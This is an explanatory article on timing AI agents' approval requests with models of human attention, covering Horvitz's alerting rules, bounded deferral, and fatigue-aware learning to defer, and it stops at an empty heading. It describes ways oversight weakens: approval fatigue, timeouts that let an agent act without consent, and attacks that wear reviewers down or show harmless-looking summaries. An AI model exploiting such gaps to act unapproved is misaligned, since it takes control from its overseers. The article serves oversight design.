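# Scheduling AI agents' approval requests with models of human attention, and what slow answers do to oversight

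## Approval requests, interruptions and the time an answer takes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Developers commonly let an agent take some steps freely but make it stop and get a person's permission before others, such as deleting files. The message asking for permission is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. Scheduling approval requests means deciding when each one should reach the reviewer, who usually has other work to do, and what the agent should do in the meantime. Since the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction have studied the related question of when a computer should interrupt a person, mostly for alarms, email and reminders.

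The mechanism is easiest to see in coding agents. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls that work together in its coding agent, Codex: a sandbox limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar arrangement, and the example below follows its documentation.

### One database migration

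Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a "paused" state to a shop's subscriptions, then opens another window to write a quarterly report. Half an hour later the agent has written the code and is ready to run a migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database. This one adds a column, copies data into it from an old column and then drops the old column. If the copying step has a mistake, the old data is lost unless somebody has a backup.

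The settings determine whether the developer hears about this. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *permission modes*, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in most interactive sessions, and it blocks production migrations. The classifier is an automated reviewer, meaning a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI's Codex has one too, a separate agent that grades requests to act outside the sandbox, considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In Claude Code, the developer can restore the human prompt by working in Manual mode or writing a rule that forces a prompt for that command. The developer in this example has done so.

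The agent then produces the name of a tool and its input, here the shell and the migration command. The software around the model pauses execution and shows a prompt. In Anthropic's documented example, the prompt for a shell command has a one-line description, the command itself, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a few options: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this pattern, sometimes yes with a switch to the classifier, and no. For the migration, the prompt might show "Apply pending migrations" above a three-word command. Neither line shows the dropped column, which is in the migration file that the developer has not read.

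The program then waits for an answer. Anthropic tells developers who build their own applications on the same software that this pause can last indefinitely. If the program cannot reasonably stay running that long, it can exit and resume the saved session later. The developer can also set up an alert by Slack, email or phone. Without one, the request sits in a terminal behind other windows. In *Claude Code Needs Notifications*, the programmer js-koo describes losing an hour this way to a request to create a file. This is a single anecdote, though a plausible one.

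If the developer approves, the migration runs. If the developer refuses and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues by another route; a refusal without a reason ends its turn. A system that does not wait forever also needs a timeout default, which is what the agent does when no answer comes: proceed, stop, or take another route. A late approval can be stale, meaning that it was given for a situation that has changed by the time the action runs. This happens, for example, if a colleague changes the same table at three o'clock and the developer approves the migration at four.

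Agents also stop to ask clarification questions, which request missing information, such as which of two databases to use, rather than permission. In Anthropic's software, these questions halt the agent through the same mechanism as approval requests, but they differ for the reviewer. The developer is the authority on which database the project should use and can often answer from memory. Whether the migration is safe depends on facts that the agent has just been working with and the developer has not, and the developer is asked because the agent may have got those facts wrong.

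Plan approval comes earlier. The agent explores the code, drafts a plan and waits for the reviewer to accept it or send it back before it edits anything. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends this for unclear requirements and high-impact restructures, and advises skipping it for obvious bug fixes. One long review at the start can replace many short ones later, but the reviewer is judging what the agent intends to do, before any problems have come up in the work. In Claude Code, the keystroke that accepts a plan also sets whether the developer will review each later edit or leave the rest of the work to the classifier.

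### What interruption management studies

Interruption management is the study and design of when and how a computer should interrupt a person. McFarlane (1997), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, observed that many advances in intelligent and multitasking systems had the side effect of interrupting users much more, and that designers had no guidelines for dealing with this. Early cases came from settings where missing a message could have serious consequences, such as flight decks and the naval weapon system Aegis, which McFarlane and Latorella (2002) used as examples. Interruptions can also cause problems themselves, and Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, cite earlier findings that they can increase stress, errors and the time a task takes.

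The central idea is that attention is scarce and that an interruption does more harm at some moments than at others. A developer halfway through a difficult paragraph loses more to a pop-up than one who has just finished a section. A breakpoint is the gap between two parts of a task, when an interruption disturbs less. Interruptibility is how little a person would lose by being interrupted at a given moment. (Writers on AI safety also use the word for the ability to stop a running agent.) The cost of interruption is the loss from breaking into the current activity, and researchers often measure it by what people would pay to avoid it. The cost of delay is the loss that grows while a message waits. Alerting systems weigh these two costs against each other, some with explicit formulas. A simpler policy, bounded deferral, holds the alert until the person is free or a maximum wait has passed,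 whichever comes first.

Both problems arise in the migration. An immediate prompt interrupts work on the report, while a deferred one leaves the agent idle. Frequent prompts also remove much of the point of delegating. Anthropic concedes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that under its cautious default settings users "can't kick off a large task and walk away".

### Noticing, reorientation and deliberation

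Response latency is the time from request to answer, and it has three parts. Noticing time lasts until the reviewer sees the request and turns to it. Reorientation time is how long the reviewer needs to recall the task and work out how far the agent has got. Deliberation time is how long the reviewer takes to decide.

In a hypothetical timeline for the migration, the request appears at 2:00 and the developer glances at the terminal at 2:40. The developer spends three minutes remembering why subscriptions needed a new column, then six minutes reading the migration file and checking for a backup, and answers at 2:49. A phone alert that got through in one minute would cut the latency from 49 minutes to 10 without shortening the reading time. Pressing yes without reading would cut it only to 43 minutes, and the developer would lose the chance to find the dropped column.

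This is why "average time to approval" is hard to interpret on its own. Shorter noticing time is nearly always good for oversight, since the agent waits less, the approval has less time to go stale, and the reviewer is under less pressure to make up for lost time. The alert does interrupt the report, but it doesn't shorten the check. Shorter reorientation time also helps. A prompt that recalls the original task and lists the tables the migration will alter reduces the searching the developer has to do. The effect of shorter deliberation time depends on the request. Two seconds may be enough for a command that runs the test suite, but for the migration it means that no check took place, even though the log will record an approval.

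The line between reorientation and deliberation is not sharp. A good summary gets the reviewer up to speed, but a reviewer who relies on it completely lets the summary determine the decision, which an attacker could exploit. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

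Deliberation time is only a rough sign of scrutiny, since a reviewer can look at a prompt for six minutes while thinking about something else. The catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses, is a more direct measure. Another concern is approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as approval requests pile up. Bengio and colleagues note that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have named it as a core vulnerability of asking people to confirm actions.

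Research on drones has split up delay in a similar way. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied how many unmanned aircraft one operator could control. They divided a vehicle's waiting time into the time the operator takes to reorient and interact with it, the time it queues behind other vehicles, and the delay caused by the operator losing awareness of the situation. When they added these waits to a simulation, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%, with lost awareness as the largest source of delay. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

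The categories don't fit approvals exactly. A developer who runs four agents at once will have queues, which here count towards noticing time, and may have to read a migration script before answering, which a drone operator doesn't. But the 36% is a reason to doubt that fewer requests will solve the problem. An operator who rarely has to step in can still lose track of what is going on, and then needs longer to catch up when the next request arrives.

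### Acknowledgement and considered judgement

Much of the research on alerts concerns messages that a person can deal with quickly. Designers of notification displays distinguish between users' goals, such as reaction, which is an immediate response to a signal, and comprehension, which means relating the information to what the user already knows and keeping it for later. For example, someone who wants to trade shares while working on an urgent document needs something like an alarm, which grabs attention and prompts an action but teaches little. Someone doing the same work who wants a feel for long-term price trends is better off with a quiet display at the edge of the screen. In tests where people browsed web pages while keeping an eye on moving text, text that faded in and out in place suited quick reactions, and a scrolling ticker suited comprehension.

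An approval request fits neither of these people. It has to interrupt, as an alarm does, and the agent can't go on until it gets a response. But the response is useful only if the reviewer first understands, within minutes, a change they may never have seen. The reviewer needs to make a considered judgement, which means deciding after understanding the proposal, its consequences and the alternatives. A reviewer who clicks yes may only be acknowledging the message to make it go away. The agent gets the same yes in both cases and runs the same command.

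### Before, during and after the action

Asking for approval is one of several ways to keep a person involved, and the others make different demands on time. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles by whether the process would produce its output without the person. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but the person can still step in and change the result. A mandatory approval is a gate, however routine. They reserve the word "oversight" for a kind of switch, and argue that someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer.

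They then sort switches by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system in real time and can intervene at once, like a developer who follows the agent's terminal, ready to press escape. In asynchronous oversight, a person periodically reviews past behaviour and corrects what the system will do in future. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five logged conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors didn't have to answer at any particular time, but they also couldn't stop a bad reply from reaching a student. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets the limits in advance, for instance with a rule that the agent may never touch the production database. The option to approve a command and never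 be asked again is partly anticipatory, since it turns a hurried answer about one command into a standing rule about many.

Baum and Laux class oversight as synchronous if a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. They therefore call a batch of decisions that someone reviews before release "synchronous with latency". An approval request is similar in this one respect. The answer may take all afternoon and still prevent the harm, provided that the agent waits. If the timeout default lets the agent proceed after ten minutes of silence, the agent no longer needs the developer's approval. The prompt looks the same, but the developer has only ten minutes to veto the action, and one who is at lunch has in effect consented.

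Current guidance is clearer about what to ask than about when to ask it. Bengio and colleagues say that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of actions. They call for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", calibrated to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable. They also cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority with four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. The migration would qualify because it is irreversible without a backup. None of the triggers depends on whether the developer is in the middle of a sentence, in a meeting or asleep.

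Interruption management adds an estimate of the reviewer's state, which these triggers leave out, and a way to weigh it against the harm done by waiting. But a model built to time alerts may not work as well for approvals. An alert has mostly done its job once the person has seen it, so the model can aim for the moment when the person will respond fastest. The fastest approvals may come from the reviewers who are most eager to get back to the work they were doing.

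## How alerting systems weigh interruption against delay

Much of the formal work on timing alerts goes back to an email project at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) proposed that a computer should notify someone only when the benefit of seeing a message sooner outweighs the disruption. The computer can't directly observe what the user is concentrating on or how much a message matters, so Horvitz and colleagues used expected values, which are averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of when AI systems should take the initiative, bases its interruption-cost term directly on this line of work.

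### Two expected costs and one rule

Horvitz and colleagues start with a list of states that the user's attention might be in, such as focused writing, browsing, a meeting or a casual conversation. Each state has its own cost for each type of alert. A small notice that fades away costs less than a box in the middle of the screen that the user has to close. If the F's are the attention states and E is the evidence about the user, then for an alert of type A:

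Expected cost of alerting = Σⱼ C(A, Fⱼ) × p(Fⱼ | E)

The formula multiplies the cost in each state by the probability that the user is in it, and adds up the results.

The cost of delay has a more general definition. Let u(A, H, t) be the value of taking action A at time t when the world is in state H. The best the user can expect from acting at time t is

V(t) = the maximum over A of Σⱼ u(A, Hⱼ, t) × p(Hⱼ | E)

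and the expected cost of delayed action is V(t₀) − V(t), where t₀ is the moment the message arrives. One of the paper's examples is a message about competitive bidding, where someone who reads it late may have lost the opportunity.

Nobody can list every action that every email might call for, so Horvitz and colleagues sort messages into urgency classes and give each class a constant rate of loss per hour of delay. The expected rate for a message is the average of these rates, weighted by the probability that the message belongs to each class.

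People also check their email without being told to. The value of an alert is therefore only the delay that it saves, compared with the time when the user would have looked anyway. The system estimates this from how often the user checks for new messages. It should send the alert if

(delay saved × expected rate of loss) − expected cost of alerting > 0

Suppose a message arrives at two o'clock. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being focused on writing, when an alert would cost two dollars, and 0.3 to the user browsing, when it would cost 20 cents. The expected cost of alerting is 1.46 dollars. The message has a one-in-four chance of being urgent, in which case delay costs six dollars an hour. Otherwise delay costs 40 cents an hour, so the expected cost of delay is 1.80 dollars an hour. If the user is equally likely to check the inbox at half past two or half past three,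 an immediate alert saves an hour of delay on average, for a net benefit of 34 cents, and the system should send it. If the user will certainly check at half past two, the alert saves only 90 cents and the system should not send it.

The rule also applies when several messages share one alert. Their values add up, while the user is interrupted only once, though the interruption is more complicated. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive in sequence are often about the same thing.

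### How Priorities estimated urgency and attention

The group put these ideas to work in an email system called Priorities. To train it to estimate urgency, a user or researcher first sorted sample messages into classes. A support vector machine, a standard type of text classifier, then learned to separate the classes. It used individual words along with features that the researchers had suspected would help: whether the message came from one person or a mailing list, the sender's position in the organisation, phrases such as "as soon as possible", references to future dates, and sentences that ended in question marks. The classifier produced a probability for each class, as the formula for the expected rate requires.

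Horvitz and colleagues trained one version on about 1,500 messages, split roughly evenly between high and low priority. In a separate check, one of them hand-scored 200 emails that had arrived over three days, from 1 to 100. The correlation with the system's scores was high, at 0.9, but the hand scores came from one person who had helped design the system.

To infer what users were attending to, the group built a Bayesian network by hand. Such a network is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, which a computer uses to update its estimates as evidence comes in. The evidence included the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, office sounds, the application in the foreground, and mouse and keyboard activity. The paper reports no test of how well the network identified what people were attending to. Only an experimental version, Priorities-Attend, used the full rule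 to decide about alerts. Microsoft employees tested another version more widely. It sorted mail by urgency and could play sounds, open messages or forward them to a phone.

Microsoft's web page for the 1999 paper *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* lists Priorities as an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox, which separates important mail from the rest. The theory's treatment of urgency thus reached a mass-market product, but its treatment of attention needed better data about when interruptions bother people.

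### Learning the cost of interruption

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) collected data on office workers with a tool called the Interruption Workbench. A camera filmed over each worker's shoulder, capturing the screen and part of the room. Software logged the application in use, typing, mouse movements, switches between programs, and signs of a completed task, such as a closed file or a sent message. A head tracker estimated whether the worker was looking at the screen, a microphone picked up conversation, and the Outlook calendar showed scheduled meetings.

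Afterwards, the workers watched their own videos and marked the points where the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high. For each level, they could also state how much they would have paid to avoid each type of interruption, such as a phone call or a visual alert. The tool used these labels to train a Bayesian network that predicted the level from the logged events. Weighting the worker's stated amounts by the predicted probabilities gave the expected cost of an interruption in dollars.

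Horvitz and Apacible report detailed results for two workers, each with five hours of recordings. The table shows how often each model correctly identified the current cost level.

| Model | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar only | 53% | 44% |
| Computer events only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer events, calendar, sound and video | 73% | 64% |
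| Model from three workers' pooled data | 55% | 66% |
| The other worker's model | 32% | 28% |

The personal models clearly learned something, and most of the gain came from data on ordinary computer activity. The calendar alone was of little use. A model trained on one worker's data did worse on the other worker than a constant guess. Pooling data from three workers fixed this for the second worker, but for the first the pooled model was barely better than guessing.

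Even the better figures may overstate how well the models would perform on a new day. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second slices and randomly assigned 85% of them to training and the rest to testing. The first worker's cost level changed only 202 times in five hours, about once every minute and a half, so nearly every test slice came from within seconds of training slices with the same label and much the same activity on the computer. On a new day, a model would have no training slices from the surrounding seconds.

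The workbench also predicted how long it would be before an interruption caused little disruption, in five bands from under a minute to over 15 minutes. A system that holds messages back depends on this forecast. For the first worker, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the same band. For the second, it was only slightly better than the constant guess, at 69% against 65%.

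Watching hours of video is a lot to ask of users, so the group's next system asked them directly whether they were busy. In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible describe a pop-up that appeared now and then with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". The researchers counted people as busy if they ignored the pop-up while using the computer or talking. After several weeks, models for four people were between 70% and 87% accurate. The researchers don't report how often each person was busy, so it is hard to tell how much better this is than guessing. The participants found the prompts somewhat annoying. Other groups have also predicted interruptibility from sensors.

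### Bounded deferral

The 1999 rule mainly compares sending an alert now with leaving the message until the user checks for it. But someone busy now may be free in a minute. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005) worked out how long a system should wait for the user to become free.

Suppose a message arrives while the user is busy. Let c be the value lost by interrupting a busy user, and assume that alerting a free one loses nothing. Let f(t) be the value lost if the user sees the message t seconds after it arrives, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy then. The system chooses a bound t, the longest it will hold the message.

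If the user is still busy at the bound, which has probability g(t), the system interrupts and the total cost is c + f(t). If the user becomes free at some earlier time s, the system delivers the message then and the only cost is f(s). The probability of becoming free in a short interval ds around s is −g′(s) ds, with a minus sign because g is falling. Adding up the possibilities gives the expected total cost:

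W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

To find the best bound, differentiate. The first part gives f′(t) g(t) + (c + f(t)) g′(t), and the integral gives −g′(t) f(t). The two terms with f(t) g′(t) cancel, leaving

W′(t) = f′(t) g(t) + c g′(t)

The first term measures the harm of extending the bound slightly, since a user who is still busy will see the message later. The second term is negative and measures the benefit, the chance that the user becomes free in the extra time and the system doesn't have to interrupt.

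Achlioptas and Horvitz then assume that busy spells follow an exponential distribution, g(t) = e^(−λt). This means that a busy user is equally likely to become free in the next second however long the spell has lasted. The average spell lasts 1/λ seconds. The derivative becomes

W′(t) = e^(−λt) (f′(t) − λc)

The exponential factor is always positive, so extending the bound lowers the expected cost as long as the message is losing value more slowly than λc. If an interruption costs one dollar and the average busy spell is 43 seconds, λc is 2.3 cents a second, or about 84 dollars an hour. Hardly any email loses value that fast, so the model strongly favours waiting when busy spells are short.

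Three policies can come out of this:

- **Alert now.** This is best if the message loses value faster than λc from the start and goes on doing so.
- **Wait until the user is free, however long that takes.** This is best if the loss never reaches λc.
- **Wait up to a bound, then interrupt.** This can be best if the loss starts slowly and then speeds up, as it does for a message about an approaching deadline.

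For the last case, Achlioptas and Horvitz use an S-shaped loss, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The rate f′(t) climbs past λc at some time t₀ and drops back below it at a later time t₁. The candidate bound is t₀, where waiting stops being worthwhile. Because W falls again after t₁, the system also has to compare W(t₀) with the cost of waiting for as long as it takes:

W∞ = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λs) f(s) ds

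At t₀ and t₁ the second derivative is W″(t) = e^(−λt) f″(t). A minimum requires W″ > 0, which holds at t₀, where the loss is accelerating. In their general analysis, Achlioptas and Horvitz give the condition as W″ < 0, which would select t₁, a local maximum of the cost. They use the correct sign for the exponential case. Microsoft's *Principals and methods for balancing the timeliness of communications and information delivery*, a patent on the same method, contains the same error.

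Their procedure for the S-shaped case has another gap. It assumes that the loss starts below λc, and it returns "Wait forever" whenever it finds fewer than two crossings. A message that is already losing value quickly when it arrives has at most one later crossing, so the procedure would hold it back even though it might need an immediate alert. Comparing c, the cost of alerting at once, with W∞ would fix this.

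Suppose a worker's busy spells last 202 seconds on average and interrupting one costs a dollar. A message arrives saying that a meeting has moved to another building. A delay of up to five minutes does no harm, but the loss then rises steadily to 20 dollars over the next minute. Alerting the worker immediately costs one dollar. Waiting until the worker is free, with no limit, has an expected cost of 3.92 dollars, because some busy spells run past the point where the message is useful. If the system waits at most five minutes before alerting the worker anyway, there is a 77% chance that the worker becomes free in time, and the expected cost is 23 cents.

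Under the exponential assumption, a fixed rate of loss per hour, as in Priorities, would never produce a maximum wait like this. The rate would always be above λc or always below it, so the system would either alert at once or wait until the user was free. A maximum wait is useful in this model only because some messages become urgent later.

### How long people stay busy

The case for bounded deferral rests on busy spells being short. To check this, Achlioptas and Horvitz went back to the two workers from the Interruption Workbench, a program manager and a software developer. The manager's busy spells lasted 21 seconds on average and the developer's 202 seconds. For a message arriving at a random moment during such a spell, they give the mean wait for a less disruptive moment as 11 seconds for the manager and 101 seconds for the developer.

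The larger source was a telephone system at Microsoft that routed calls using people's own definitions of "busy". Over three working days, between 10am and 4pm, the researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 people, including programme managers, developers, testers and administrators. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

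The reported waits of 11 and 101 seconds are half the average spells, which would be right if every spell were the same length. When lengths vary, a random message is more likely to arrive during a long spell, because long spells take up more of the day. With exponential spells, as in the model, the average remaining wait is as long as the average spell, or 21 and 202 seconds. For the 113 people, the mean and standard deviation imply an average wait of about 53 seconds, longer than the average spell. A companion paper, *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005), describes the spell lengths as an upper bound on the waits. Although no message waits longer than the spell it arrives in, the average wait can exceed the average spell. The case for deferring email still holds, since 53 seconds is a short wait.

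The definition of "busy" is a bigger concern. The 113 people had defined it with rules about which application was active and whether there was conversation in the office. If a developer's rule was that using the code editor meant busy, a ten-second look at a web page would split one busy spell in two. Some of the short spells may therefore come from people switching windows while still thinking about the same problem.

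The exponential assumption is also doubtful. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, but here the standard deviation is larger. This suggests that the longer someone has been busy, the less likely they are to become free in the next second, although differences between people could produce the same pattern. If the chance does fall over time, the benefit of waiting falls too. A bound on the wait can then make sense even for a message that loses value at a constant rate. Achlioptas and Horvitz were already working on policies that take this into account.

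Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani also applied deferral to one working week of email for two people, using logs of when each had been busy. They calculated that a maximum wait of four minutes would have cut the alerts that arrived during busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. They counted each wait from the start of the busy spell, which makes these figures conservative. Because the result was calculated from logs, it doesn't show whether fewer alerts would have improved the two people's work, or what the two would have done with the messages.

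### What the models take for granted

In all of these models, the value of a message is independent of the reader's state of mind. In the 1999 equations, attention affects the cost of the interruption and how soon the user is likely to check for messages unprompted. But the value of acting, u(A, H, t), depends only on the action, the state of the world and the time. Taking the maximum over A therefore assumes that the user takes the best available action as soon as they know about the message, even if they are busy with something else. In bounded deferral, f(t) likewise depends only on the delay. This is reasonable for news that a meeting has moved, which a distracted person can easily understand. Writers on AI agents often make a similar assumption. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), for example, models several agents that put questions to one busy person and assumes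 that all the answers are correct.

The assumption matters more for approvals, because a tired or hurried reviewer may give a worse answer. The Microsoft patent lists requests and tasks from an "autonomous system" alongside emails and phone calls as items a computer could defer, and it weighs interruption against delay in the same way for all of them.

The models also leave out how long the user will be free. In them, an alert causes no disruption and the delay ends as soon as the user is free, as if reading and responding took no time. The Interruption Workbench did predict when a period of at least five or ten minutes in which interruptions would cause little disruption would begin, but the bounded deferral formula has no term for that forecast. Twenty seconds between tasks is enough to learn that a meeting has moved, but the developer in the migration example needed three minutes to remember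 what the change was for and another six to read it.

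## Adapting the alerting model to approvals

The version below adds a term for hurried judgement to the bounded deferral formula that Achlioptas and Horvitz derived for messages. The term is not part of their work, and the example uses invented prices and probabilities to show how the rule behaves.

### The price of a hurried answer

Suppose that an agent's proposal is harmful with probability p, and that the harm costs H if the reviewer lets it through. A free reviewer catches a share d_free of harmful proposals, and a busy one catches d_busy. The expected harm that gets past a free reviewer is pH(1 − d_free), and the expected harm that gets past a busy one is pH(1 − d_busy). Asking a busy reviewer therefore costs an extra

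Q = pH(d_free − d_busy)

With the harm that gets through added, and with c, f(t) and g(t) as before, the expected total cost is

W(t) = (c + Q + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds + pH(1 − d_free)

The last term is the harm that even a free reviewer would miss. It is the same whatever the maximum wait t, so it has no effect on the timing. The rest is the old formula with c + Q in place of c. With exponential busy spells averaging 1/λ seconds and a constant delay cost of k per second, it pays to wait for the reviewer to become free when

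k < λ(c + Q)

Dividing both sides by λ makes this easier to read. The left side becomes k/λ, the average loss from the wait, and the right side becomes the loss from the disturbance plus the loss from the poorer check.

In this example, a reviewer's busy spells last 43 seconds on average, as they did among Microsoft's telephone users. Interrupting a busy reviewer costs 50 cents, and delay costs two cents a second, or 72 dollars an hour. One proposal in a hundred is harmful and would do 1,000 dollars of damage. A free reviewer catches half of the harmful proposals and a busy one catches a fifth. Under the old rule, the system should interrupt at once, because λc is 1.2 cents a second, less than the cost of delay. But Q, the expected extra damage from asking a busy reviewer, is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.3, or three dollars. Adding Q to the interruption cost raises the right side to 8.1 cents a second,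 which is more than the cost of delay, so the system should wait.

At these prices, a gap of only four percentage points between the two catch rates would be enough to change the answer from interrupting to waiting. The formula doesn't assume that the free reviewer is the better one. A developer in the middle of other work on the same database might judge the migration better than one who is idle at the end of a long day. Q would then be negative, and the rule would favour interrupting sooner.

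A catch rate also doesn't count the harmless proposals that a reviewer refuses, so a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. If each wrong refusal costs R, and being busy raises the share of harmless proposals that reviewers refuse by e, the extra cost is (1 − p)Re. With R at five dollars and e at two percentage points, this adds only ten cents to Q. It would matter more for an agent whose refused tasks are expensive to redo.

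Research on robots had already included the helper's accuracy in the decision to ask. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) treated a person's answer as an observation that reduces a robot's uncertainty about its own state. Their model included people's availability and accuracy, both of which the robot learned while carrying out its task. The robot's requests resemble clarification questions, though, because it requests information that it has identified as missing.

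### Free for seconds or free to read

The 43 seconds in the example depend on how people themselves define being busy, and are far short of the nine minutes the developer needed for the migration. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task, follow a plan across many steps and remember what the agent has already done. Someone between two emails may count as free but not have time to do any of this.

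Phone users make a similar distinction. *Investigating User-perceived Impacts of Contextual Factors on Opportune Moments* (2024) asked 74 of them how suitable moments were for four stages of dealing with a notification: the phone making a sound, a glance, engaging with the content, and acting on it. People had a lower threshold for a good moment to glance, and engaging and acting were the two most similar stages. These are people's own impressions, and ordinary notifications are less demanding than a migration script, but they suggest that a scheduler trained to find moments for glancing will count too many moments as suitable for approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that, when an agent hands control to a person, the time until the person acknowledges the handover be measured separately from the time until they are competently in control.

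Suppose "free" means having enough uninterrupted time to read the proposal properly, and that this happens every 30 minutes on average. All other numbers stay the same. The table compares the expected cost of interrupting at once with that of waiting, leaving out the harm that even a free reviewer would miss.

| What the model includes | Average wait | Interrupt now | Wait until free |
|---|---|---|---|
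| Disturbance and delay only | 43 seconds | $0.50 | $0.86 |
| Disturbance, delay and poorer judgement | 43 seconds | $3.50 | $0.86 |
| Disturbance, delay and poorer judgement | 30 minutes | $3.50 | $36.00 |

With a realistic definition of "free", interrupting at once is again the better choice under the rule. Waiting would be better only if the average wait were under 175 seconds, the harm cost more than about 11,800 dollars, or delay cost less than seven dollars an hour. One way to reduce the cost of delay is to give the agent something else to do.

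Interrupting now is the cheaper of two poor options here. The busy reviewer still misses four harmful proposals in five, which comes to eight dollars of expected damage per request. The reviewer could also stop writing and read the migration properly. If this costs 12 dollars in lost work and raises the catch rate to that of a free reviewer, a hurried look is still cheaper when the possible harm is 1,000 dollars, but stopping to read is cheaper above about 3,800 dollars. With these figures, stopping to read always costs less than waiting half an hour. So for high stakes the model can recommend a large interruption straight away, which interruption management usually tries to avoid. However, a prompt can't ensure that the reviewer stops to read properly.

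The exponential assumption is also less plausible for long stretches of free time than for short ones, because meetings and lunch breaks are scheduled. If the calendar shows that the developer's meeting ends in two minutes and the next hour is empty, waiting costs 2.40 dollars, less than the 3.50 for interrupting. The calendar helped little in predicting the cost of interruption from moment to moment in Horvitz and Apacible's recordings, but it may be better at predicting when long stretches of free time begin.

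### When each request affects the next

So far the catch rates have been constants. If reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, asking about one action also makes them check later ones less well. Parts of this problem have been dealt with in work on learning to defer, where a model learns which cases a classifier should decide itself and which it should hand to people.

One part of the adaptation is adding capacity limits, because without them a system would send every case to the expert it rates best. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a system that estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case. It then assigns all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Missed fraud and false alarms can have different costs.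 In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the model of the experts because joint training can leave the classifier poorly trained on the cases that usually go to people. The classifier then performs worst on those cases when nobody is available. The same could happen to an automated reviewer that takes over while the developer is away. DeCCaF doesn't model fatigue, so it treats an analyst as equally accurate on a given case at the start and end of the day's quota.

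Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. In their system, FALCON, an expert's accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. It rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ / ρ_peak)² up to the peak

w(ρ) = w_floor + (w_peak − w_floor) / (1 + e^(s(ρ − ρ_mid))) after it

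Here s sets the steepness of the decline and ρ_mid is its midpoint. In a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example curves starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after five cases, falls to 85% after about 38 and levels off towards 70%. ρ increases by one only when a case goes to the expert, not when the AI handles it. FALCON learns by trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning) to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits.

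Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including tissue slides and photographs of everyday objects. They scored each method by its accuracy across all divisions of the work between person and AI. On the everyday objects, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best competing method scored 71.0; on slides of colon tissue, the scores were 84.1 and 83.2. FALCON's lead on the everyday objects was about 2.5 points when the simulated experts barely tired and more than four when they tired quickly, even though it had not been trained on those fatigue patterns.

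All of the experts were simulated. One test used a performance curve from real radiologists, who found 78% of what they should have found in mammograms at first and 66% after 100 readings in a row, but the researchers applied it to simulated answers about colon slides.

Three features of FALCON would need to change before it could schedule approvals. First, every case in the model is equally tiring, so a command that runs the tests counts as much as a migration. Second, experts don't recover until the next session, so the model can recommend asking less often but not holding a request until after lunch. Third, a tired expert picks at random among the wrong answers. With only two possible answers, such an expert would refuse a safe command as readily as approve a harmful one, whereas approval fatigue mostly makes people approve.

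### A simulated limit on oversight

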